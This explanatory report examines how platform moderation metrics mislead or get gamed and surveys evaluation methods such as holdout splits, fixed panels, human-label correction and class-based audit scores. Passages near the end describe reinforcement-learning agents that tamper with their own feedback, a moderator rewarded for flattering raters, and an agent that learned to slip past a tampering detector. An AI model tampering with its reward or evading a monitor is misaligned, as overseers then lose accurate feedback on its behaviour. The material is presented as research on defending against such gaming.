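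After the switch, the estimated positions of contributors and notes were less clearly divided into two clusters. This was also true of contributors who rated notes in both periods, so a change of membership can't be the whole explanation. Bertani and colleagues call this a fall in polarisation, but the algorithm infers positions from ratings, and the new rule gave contributors a reason to rate differently. A banner told them that the majority no longer decided, and new contributors earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual verdict. Partisans can therefore gain by rating a note helpful when they expect both sides to approve of it, even if they privately disagree. Such ratings would bring the estimated positions closer together without changing anyone's beliefs.

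To check whether the change appeared without the algorithm's estimates, the researchers built networks directly from the ratings. They linked two contributors positively if one usually approved of the other's notes and negatively if one usually disapproved. They then measured how neatly the contributors split into two opposing camps, relative to the same network with its positive and negative links shuffled. A score of 1 would mean a perfect split, and 0 would mean a split no neater than chance would produce.

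| Measure | Before the switch | After the switch | After, contributors from both periods only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into two camps | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Negative links | 32% | 39% | 45% |

The camps became less distinct even when measured separately from the algorithm's own estimates, but contributors disapproved of one another more often, so whether polarisation fell depends on how it is defined. Bertani and colleagues suggest that a "not helpful" rating is easier to justify because a rater can point to one obvious flaw instead of checking every source. If so, some contributors may be raising their own standing with easy negative ratings. Both network measures use the same ratings as the algorithm, so any distortion from strategic rating would affect them too.

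The study's only evidence from outside the system concerns the notes' quality. The researchers drew 80 notes at random from each period and asked ten independent people to judge each one. On a scale from −100 (everyone finds the note unhelpful) to +100 (everyone finds it helpful), the average rose from 15.5 to 28.8. The researchers call this an improvement in their discussion, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The notes may still have improved, because samples of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, and this one was 0.24. The algorithm's own estimate of the notes' average helpfulness did not change significantly either.

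The number of people rating notes also roughly doubled around the same time, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had begun four days before the switch, which may have moved attention to subjects that divided American partisans less. No comparison group kept using the old rule. The study therefore doesn't establish that contributors became less polarised, or that they gamed the estimates. To find out, someone would have had to ask a fixed group of contributors what they thought of the other side before and after the switch.

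Better notes might also do little to help readers. Research that Bertani and colleagues cite found that only about 13% of posts that attract a note ever display one, on average 26 hours after the post appears. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours.

### Facebook's detection rate

Companies' published figures can mislead in simpler ways. For years Facebook reported the share of the hate speech it removed that its own systems had found before any user reported it. By 2021 this share was about 97%. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to the documents, Facebook staff estimated that the company's automated systems were removing posts that accounted for only 3–5% of the views of hate speech on the platform.

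The two figures are consistent. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages that each get the same number of views. The platform removes 40, and its software found 39 of those before anyone reported them. The detection rate is then 97.5%, although 96% of the hateful posts are still online. The rate counts only removed posts, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech Facebook removed.

The rate also rose for a reason unrelated to better detection. The Journal reported that in 2019 Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made the technology look more successful in the public statistics. In the example, suppose users' reports had originally led to 11 removals on top of the software's 39, a detection rate of 78%. If the platform makes reporting so awkward that only one of those 11 removals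 still happens, the rate rises to 97.5%, even though ten more hateful posts stay up. Facebook's changes are the clearest case of gaming among the examples here, although they were reportedly meant to save money.

### Prevalence and what users say they experience

Facebook replied in 2021 that the right measure was prevalence, which is based on views. It said hate speech prevalence had fallen by almost half over three quarters, to about 0.05% of views. Prevalence is a better measure than the detection rate because reviewers label a sample of what people view, including posts nobody reported. It also reflects demotion, since demoted posts get fewer views.

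Many people can see hate speech even when it makes up a very small share of views. The participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day, or about 1,100 a week. If one view in 2,000 is of hate speech and these views are spread evenly, about 42% of people reading at that rate will see at least one hateful post in a week. In practice the views are probably concentrated among some users, so fewer people would see any hate speech and some would see a lot. Prevalence is an average over all views, so it would be the same in both cases.

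Meta also surveyed Instagram users directly in 2021. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to the company as a consultant, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that 13% of respondents aged 13 to 15 had reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on the app in the seven days before the survey. Many of these advances probably happen in private messages, which a sample of public posts would miss. Users may also be upset by things that no rule forbids.

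People may misremember dates or disagree about what counts as harassment, so a survey figure alone can't show that a prevalence figure is wrong. Comparing how the two figures change over time is more useful. If prevalence fell by half while just as many users reported being harassed, the company would have reason to suspect that its rules or reviewers were missing what troubled people. It could then ask respondents for examples and check whether its prevalence measure would have counted them.

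### Hateful posts and hateful views on X

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company stopped removing many hateful posts and said it would demote such posts instead, a policy it called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". Musk claimed that hate speech went down, while outside researchers found that it went up. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) argues that both claims may be correct, because Musk was talking about how often hateful posts were viewed and the researchers were counting the posts themselves.

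Suppose the number of hateful posts rises by half, but demotion cuts the views of each by two-thirds. Total views of hateful posts then fall by half. This would be an improvement in what the typical user sees, but people whom the posts insult by name may disagree, since a demoted reply can still reach its target.

Studies of posts have fairly consistently found that hateful posts increased after the purchase, but they are less consistent about why or for how long. In one early count, posts containing hateful terms rose from 84 an hour in the week before the purchase to 398 an hour just after it, then soon fell back. Hickey and colleagues, whose study Stray considers the best available, found about 50% more hateful posts in the months after the purchase. They used Perspective API to identify toxic posts and allowed for changes in overall activity. However, the rise began before the company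 changed its policies, and a later peak coincided with a boycott of Bud Light over its work with a transgender influencer, so political events may have mattered more than the new owner.

Only X can count views directly, and it has published little. In November 2022 Musk posted a graph showing that views of hate speech had fallen by a third from their level before a recent spike, but he did not define hate speech or explain the method. The analytics firm Sprinklr later examined posts from January and February 2023 that contained at least one of about 300 slurs on a list from Twitter. The posts it judged toxic received a third as much engagement as the others. In July 2023 X said that posts it had labelled as hateful reached 81% fewer people than "healthy" ones.

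These comparisons suggest that demotion worked, but they don't show that it reduced the number of times people saw hate speech. Sprinklr compared toxic posts with other posts in the same two months, and toxic posts may have drawn less engagement under the old policy too. The 81% figure covers only posts that X had found and labelled, so it leaves out whatever the company missed, as Facebook's detection rate does.

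Outside evidence, however, suggests that demotion did not sharply reduce the reach of hateful posts. Hickey and colleagues found that likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, and a separate study of antisemitic posts found no change in likes and reposts per post after the purchase. Both figures should have fallen if the audience had shrunk sharply. But likes are only a proxy for views, and these studies used different definitions of hate from Sprinklr's and covered different months.

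Suspension counts don't settle the dispute either. X suspended 104,565 accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of 2022 and 2,326 in the second half of 2024. The drop could reflect better behaviour or weaker enforcement, and the softer penalties that X had introduced would lower the count in any case. X could resolve much of the dispute by giving outside researchers a random sample of post views from before and after the policy change and letting them label the posts using one published definition.

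## Methods that separate selecting a strategy from judging it

If X gave outsiders a random sample of post views to label, its own labels would no longer determine how successful its policy looked. Platforms can also separate selecting a strategy from judging it at other points. Each method below prevents one way that selecting a strategy by its score can distort the evidence about it, but leaves others possible.

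| Method | Link it cuts | What it exposes or prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select on some users and judge on others | between a strategy's luck and its final result | winners that were merely lucky | a bias that the grader applies to everyone |
| Follow a fixed panel | between the strategy and who gets counted | bans, departures and new accounts | hidden opinions and unanswered surveys |
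| Correct the grader with human labels | between the grader's errors and the estimate | wording that the grader scores too low | whatever people can't tell from a post |
| Rate actions drawn separately from those carried out | between an action and the feedback on it | rewards for influencing the raters | the raters' own mistakes |
| Give equivalent posts the same score | between the choice of wording and the score | switching to a low-scoring version | wordings that nobody has listed |

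### Judging on users who played no part in the selection

The simplest method is to randomly split an experiment's users into two halves. The platform picks the winning strategy by its score in one half, then reports that strategy's score in the other half. Any luck that helped the strategy win came from the particular users in the first half, so it doesn't carry over to the second.

The grader's bias does carry over to the other half of the users. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, the winner's average score was 3.55 and its average outcome was 1.77. Suppose that half the variance of the error was luck and half was a bias towards certain strategies, such as those that produce bland prose. Luck and bias then each add 0.89 to the winner's score. In the other half of the users, the luck disappears and the score drops to 2.66, which is still 0.89 too high because of the bias.

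On a discussion platform, each half should consist of whole communities. Otherwise, a quarrel between users in different halves will introduce some of the same random variation into both.

In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) use a version that makes fuller use of the data to compare rules for deciding which variant of a feature to launch at Netflix. They divide the users in each past experiment into, say, ten groups, use a rule to choose a variant based on nine of them, and measure that variant's outcome in the tenth. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once, then average the results.

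For a rule that launches a variant whenever its score rises, they derive what each method of evaluation reports on average. Leaving out a common constant, the formulas are:

true return = C ÷ √(V + v)

estimate without splitting = (C + c) ÷ √(V + v)

estimate with splitting = C ÷ √(V + v′)

C is the covariance, across experiments, between the true effects on the score and on the outcome, and c is the covariance between the chance errors in the estimates of those effects. V is the variance of the true effects on the score, and v is the variance of the chance errors in their estimates. Splitting removes c. It also replaces v with the slightly larger v′, because the rule chooses using data from fewer users, and this larger variance makes the estimate a little too low.

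In the simulation's standard settings, with a million users per variant, C and c happen to be equal, so the estimate without splitting is twice the true return. By the same formulas, the estimate is about 3.5% too low when splitting into ten groups and about 23% too low when splitting into two. Adding more past experiments doesn't help the unsplit estimate, because its bias depends on the number of users in each experiment.

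Chou and colleagues applied the method to 123 past tests at Netflix. Without splitting, a rule that accepted a significant gain in either of two scores looked far better than one that required a gain in the newer score. With splitting, the two rules looked about equally good. The estimated improvement over Netflix's existing rule was 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. Netflix adopted the rule that accepted a gain in either score.

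Netflix measured its real business objective in its holdout group. If a moderation team measures only the grader's score in such a group, it will remove the effect of luck in selecting a strategy, but it won't learn anything about the grader's bias.

### Noise that a score shares with its outcome

A platform with many past experiments can check whether the strategies that lowered its toxicity score also made people feel warmer towards the other side. If it estimates both effects from the same users, the score will usually look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose one experiment's treatment group happens to include a few more bad-tempered people. They write ruder posts and rate the other side more coldly, so the strategy seems to have made both measures worse. If another experiment's treatment group happens to include fewer, both measures seem to improve. The two estimated effects will therefore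 be correlated across the archive, even if none of the strategies did anything.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, express this as a sum:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4 ÷ n) × covariance between users

Here n is the number of users in each experiment, half of them in the treatment group. Suppose politeness and warmth each have a standard deviation of 1 among users and a correlation of 0.5, and each experiment has 10,000 users. The noise adds 4 ÷ 10,000 × 0.5 = 0.0002 to the covariance of the estimated effects. If the true effects on politeness and warmth are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.02, the estimated effects will still have a correlation of 0.25. Adding more experiments to the archive would only make the estimate of this misleading figure more precise.

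One correction is to multiply each user's contribution to the effect on the score by the effect on the outcome among everyone else in the experiment. A user's bad temper then affects only one factor in each product, so it averages out. Estimating the effect on the score from half of the users and the effect on the outcome from the other half works for the same reason. Subtracting the noise term takes less computation, but it requires the covariance between users to be the same in every experiment.

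Bibaut and colleagues studied 96 comparisons at Netflix. The line relating effects on a long-term measure to effects on a short-term one was about 50% steeper with a million users per experiment than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%. They measured this error against their own corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the test shows that the correction is consistent across sample sizes more than that it is accurate.

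Later work extends the approach to nonlinear relationships. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) divides past data into four parts so that different users supply different pieces of the estimate. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2025) tests similar estimators on simulated archives, using past experiments to predict the long-term outcome of a new one.

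Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, objects that the correction can make it harder to choose between scores. Suppose the true effects of scores A and B have covariances of 1.0 and 0.8 with the outcome, and shared noise adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's. Without correction, the covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. A perfect correction reduces the gap to 0.2. The uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same while the gap shrinks to a quarter, so the platform needs 16 times as many experiments to rank A first as reliably.

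Provenzano found this pattern in 262 experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, with 69 scores as candidate stand-ins for customers' long-term value. The scores that shared the most noise with the outcome also tended to agree with it best when he measured the two on separate customers. In simulations based on this archive, the uncorrected method ordered a pair of scores correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the most thorough correction and 85% for a mild one that adjusted only for noise in the score itself. The outcome at Zalando was exceptionally noisy, as only about a tenth of the variation in its measured effects was real. In a test on real experiments, the methods came out in nearly the order the simulation had predicted, although no single difference was statistically significant.

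His result depends on whether a score that distinguishes between people also tracks the effects of treatments. Gaming breaks that connection, for example when a tool lowers toxicity scores by rewriting hostile people's posts politely. To find out whether it can trust a score, a platform should therefore remove the shared noise. If it only wants to rank several scores, it should first check whether the noise contains useful information, as Provenzano did with separate halves.

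A score can track the real outcome on average and still fail for some groups. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) rates a score partly by how often it points in the wrong direction within segments of users. Its 80 tests were simulations based on advertising and video data, but the check is easy to copy. A moderation team might start with political minorities, who can fall silent while the overall toxicity score improves.

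### Following the same people

To assemble a fixed panel, researchers draw a random sample of users before the experiment and randomly assign them to the strategies. They measure everyone at the start and end, and count each person under their original strategy, even if they have left or lost their account. People who join later don't enter the panel. In the 100-commenter example, the ban and the 40 neutral newcomers would leave mean extremity at 0.34, and only persuasion would lower it.

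Banned people write no posts for a grader to score. Giving them a score of 0 would reward the ban. Carrying forward each person's last score would avoid that mistake but miss any later change, including people becoming more extreme because of the ban. It is better to contact everyone privately and ask them to rate the other side or write a few sentences on the disputed question.

Some people won't answer, and even a few refusals can make it unclear whether a new strategy raised or lowered warmth. Suppose everyone in the control group answers, with an average warmth of 50 out of 100. Under the new strategy, 95% answer, with an average of 52. If the missing 5% would all have answered 0, the true average is 49.4, and if they would all have answered 100, it is 54.4. These extremes are unlikely, but people who have just lost their accounts may well be colder than average. Researchers should report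 both limits and spend more effort on reaching the last few people than on enlarging the panel.

A panel also needs its control group. Suppose researchers recruit only users whose extremity averaged 0.9 last month, on a platform where the overall mean is 0.34. If users' scores have a correlation of 0.6 from one month to the next, the recruits will average about 0.68 this month even without any moderation, because some of them were unusually extreme last month. Comparing the recruits with similar users under the current strategy removes this drop from the estimated effect.

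A fixed panel exposes strategies that work by changing who gets counted, but it exposes self-censorship only if the researchers compare panel members' private answers with their posts. The researchers should also hide the panel's membership from the moderation team and its software. Otherwise the platform could treat panel members more gently than everyone else.

### Correcting a grader with human labels

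If a grader misses a new kind of insult, it will miss it in both halves of a split and in a fixed panel's posts. People would have to read the posts to discover the error, but they don't have to read them all. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. A language model labels a large sample of posts, and both the model and human readers label a small random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator for labels of 1 (hostile, for example) and 0 (not hostile):

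estimate = grader's average in the large sample − average of (grader's label − human label) in the small sample

The subtraction removes the grader's average error, whatever caused it. In an example with invented figures, the grader labels 10,000 posts for each strategy, and people label another 400.

| Share of hostile posts | Current strategy | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Grader, large sample | 30% | 20% |
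| Grader, small sample | 31% | 20% |
| People, small sample | 23% | 23% |
| Grader's average error | +8 points | −3 points |
| Corrected estimate | 22% | 23% |

The corrected estimates show no fall in hostile posts under the new strategy, although the grader alone showed a fall of a third. Under the new strategy, users have switched to coded insults that people recognise and the grader doesn't. The platform would have missed this if it had measured the grader's error only under the current strategy and applied it to both, because it would have reported 12% for the new one. Each strategy needs its own human labels because a strategy can change the grader's error as well as the posts.

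The uncertainty has two parts:

variance = variance of the grader's labels ÷ n + variance of the differences ÷ m

Here n is the size of the large sample and m is the size of the small one. Suppose that, under the current strategy, the grader wrongly flagged 40 of the 400 posts and missed 8. The corrected estimate then has a 95% margin of about 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 points for the 400 human labels alone. Matching the smaller margin without the grader would take roughly 180 more human labels, and a more accurate grader would save more. If the grader wrongly flagged 24 posts and missed 36 under the new strategy, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 4-point fall to a 6-point rise, which rules out the 10-point fall that the grader reported.

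According to *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), the bias cancels because both of the grader's averages estimate the same quantity in the same population. This would not hold if people labelled only posts that users had reported. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) says that most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label. A platform would break that assumption if it sent extra posts to reviewers whenever a strategy looked bad, although newer versions can allow for some selection of this kind.

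Human labels reveal misleading wording only when it misleads the grader but not people. If a tool rewrites every insult politely, human readers will also label the results as harmless. The labels also don't show who has left the platform. Banning hostile users lowers the score from human labels as well as the grader's, so a platform also needs the panel.

### Rating actions that nobody has carried out

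An AI moderator that learns while it operates can influence the feedback it learns from. Suppose it learns from community members' ratings, and members who have just been flattered rate everything more highly. Ordinary reinforcement learning will then teach the moderator to flatter. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a way to remove this incentive in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

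In each situation, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training uses only that rating.

Suppose a calm reply deserves a rating of 1 and flattery deserves 0, but carrying out flattery adds 5 to the next rating. In ordinary training, flattery is rated 5 and the calm reply 1, so training favours flattery. If the action carried out and the action rated are drawn independently, and the system flatters half the time, either action's rating gets the bonus half the time. The calm reply then averages 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and flattery averages 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, so training favours the calm reply.

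Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training step is the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings, provided that tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating. That assumption can easily fail. If flattery makes members rate only flattery more favourably, its rating averages 2.5 while the calm reply's stays at 1, and the system learns to flatter.

They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the feedback, so the agent could raise its own feedback by pushing a block. The table compares the results for one of the two learning algorithms they adapted with those for two agents trained on ordinary rewards.

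| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ratings of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Ratings of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with ratings of single actions, because an agent trained that way gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. Independent draws reduced tampering from 18% to 6% with one algorithm and from 26% to 12% with the other. Each figure is an average of only two training runs. The ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was far more reliable than a person would be.

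A platform could adapt this by having people outside a community rate interventions that the AI moderator proposes for that community but doesn't carry out there. EvoCorps, for example, is rewarded for how a thread changes after its agents post, so creating a false majority increases the reward if the thread becomes milder. A supervisor who rated the plan beforehand could object to dozens of accounts posing as ordinary people.

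The main difficulty is that the supervisor has to foresee an action's effects. Uesato and colleagues assume that ratings already take long-term consequences into account, but nobody can reliably say how a ban will affect a community six months later. The method also doesn't correct a mistaken aim, so if the supervisor approves of whatever lowers the grader's score, the system will learn to do that.

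### Audit scores and equivalent posts

Regulators who judge platforms by a published score should expect platforms to optimise that score. MediaLaws' *Platform responsibility under the DSA and the OSA* reports that by May 2026 authorities were enforcing both the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the British regulator, has proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test their recommendation systems.

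*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines one way to cheat such an audit. Suppose two versions of a harmful post mean the same thing but differ in, say, wording, caption or thumbnail, and the auditor's classifier scores one at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. A platform can show only the version that scores 0.2. If such posts make up 20% of its recommendations and everything else scores 0, its average score falls from 0.18 to 0.04, while users see just as much harm.

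Their remedy is for the auditor to publish classes of equivalent posts and give every post the highest score in its class. Both versions then count as 0.9, and switching between them gains the platform nothing. Burnat and Davidson prove three results:

- A score that rates each version separately is open to manipulation as soon as two versions in the same class have different scores.
- Among all rules that give a class a single score and never lower any version's score, taking the highest raises scores the least. A single score that is no lower than any version's own score must be at least as high as the highest of them.
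- The new score puts a ceiling on harm, whatever the platform chooses to show.

The ceiling is:

harmful share of exposure ≤ (average score ÷ a) + e

Here a is the lowest class score among the harmful classes, and e is the largest share of exposure that could go to posts whose class has the wrong label. If the average score is limited to 0.20, a is 0.9 and there are no labelling errors, at most 22% of exposure can be harmful. If e is 0.18, this maximum rises to 40%. If the auditor scored each version separately, a would be 0.2, and up to 100% of exposure could be harmful.

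This certificate requires the classifier to recognise at least one version in every harmful class. If its highest score in some class is 0.05, the ceiling is 400%. The labels also have to be reliable for each version, because even if annotators agree on most posts, a platform could show only the few they got wrong. Burnat and Davidson estimate that collecting three judgements on each of 20 versions would take about an hour of annotators' time per class, but they haven't tried this in a real audit.

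The researchers checked the mathematics in several ways. For a small example with six posts, they tried all 53,130 ways of dividing exposure between them in steps of 5%. Some divisions exceeded the ceiling by as much as 0.88 when versions were scored separately, but none exceeded it with class scores. Two independent logical constraint solvers agreed on all 15 questions, and a third program confirmed the result for a toy audit with three rounds. In 500 invented catalogues of posts, a platform that maximised its own benefit within the limit showed only harmful content when the auditor scored versions separately. With class scores, the harmful share averaged 11.6%, or 26.6% if each class was given its average score instead of its highest.

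These checks support the proofs but don't show how large the problem is on real platforms. The catalogues were designed so that every harmful post had a low-scoring version that was also slightly more profitable. The analysis also leaves out new wordings the auditor hasn't listed, attacks on the classifier, sampling error and bargaining over which posts count as equivalent.

Deciding which posts are equivalent is difficult. When Burnat and Davidson applied a stricter standard in their six-post example, one harmful class split in two, and the value of a fell from 0.85 to 0.10. A looser standard risks grouping harmless posts with harmful ones. The decision also depends on what the score is meant to measure. A rude and a polite version of the same claim belong together if the score measures opinions, but not if it measures abuse. Taking the highest score in each class also spreads false alarms,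 because one misjudged version of a harmless post raises the score of all the others.

The quality of an audit also depends on who carries it out. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits, but Pecher, Srba and colleagues (2026) write that little is known about how auditors work or how effective they are. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave relatively critical opinions, and X then hired another firm, BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). X may have switched for other reasons. But a platform that chose its auditors by their verdicts would also be selecting by a score, and no scoring rule could prevent that.

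### Limiting gaming without revealing it

Class scores and independently drawn actions remove the benefit of particular kinds of gaming, but they don't measure how much gaming remains. Fixed panels and human labels provide evidence of remaining gaming, because their results can fail to improve when the score does. A split can also provide this evidence if the platform measures the outcome in the second half. Several common safeguards only limit gaming, so a platform that relies on them may wrongly believe it has checked for it.

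Adding objectives is one such safeguard. The controllers that Tessa and colleagues tested counted lost activity as well as harmful posts, which reduced the benefit of driving users away. Chou and colleagues describe a simpler form called a guardrail, which blocks a launch if some other measure, such as the number of app crashes, gets worse. But because the guardrail then helps select which changes launch, their results on it will look better than they should.

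Stopping a search early keeps the optimisation pressure low, but the platform can't use the score to decide when to stop, because the score usually keeps rising after the outcome has begun to fall. To find that point, the platform has to measure the outcome at several levels of pressure, or know in advance how far the score and the outcome can diverge. Even stopping at the right point doesn't show how much of the gain came from gaming.

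Penalties for departing from a baseline have a similar weakness, since a small departure can be enough to game a score. A rule that limited a new strategy to changing the treatment of 15% of users would still allow it to ban 15 of the 100 commenters. A penalty also applies to useful departures as well as harmful ones, so a strong penalty may block improvements.

In one experiment by Uesato and colleagues, a good detector of tampering failed once it became part of the training. They first trained a network to recognise tampering, and it caught every episode in which an agent trained without it tampered. They then trained a new agent, subtracting the detector's estimate from its reward and ending an episode whenever the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The new agent eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time instead of pushing one. It tampered in 84% of episodes,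 slightly more than the agent trained on ordinary rewards, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector.
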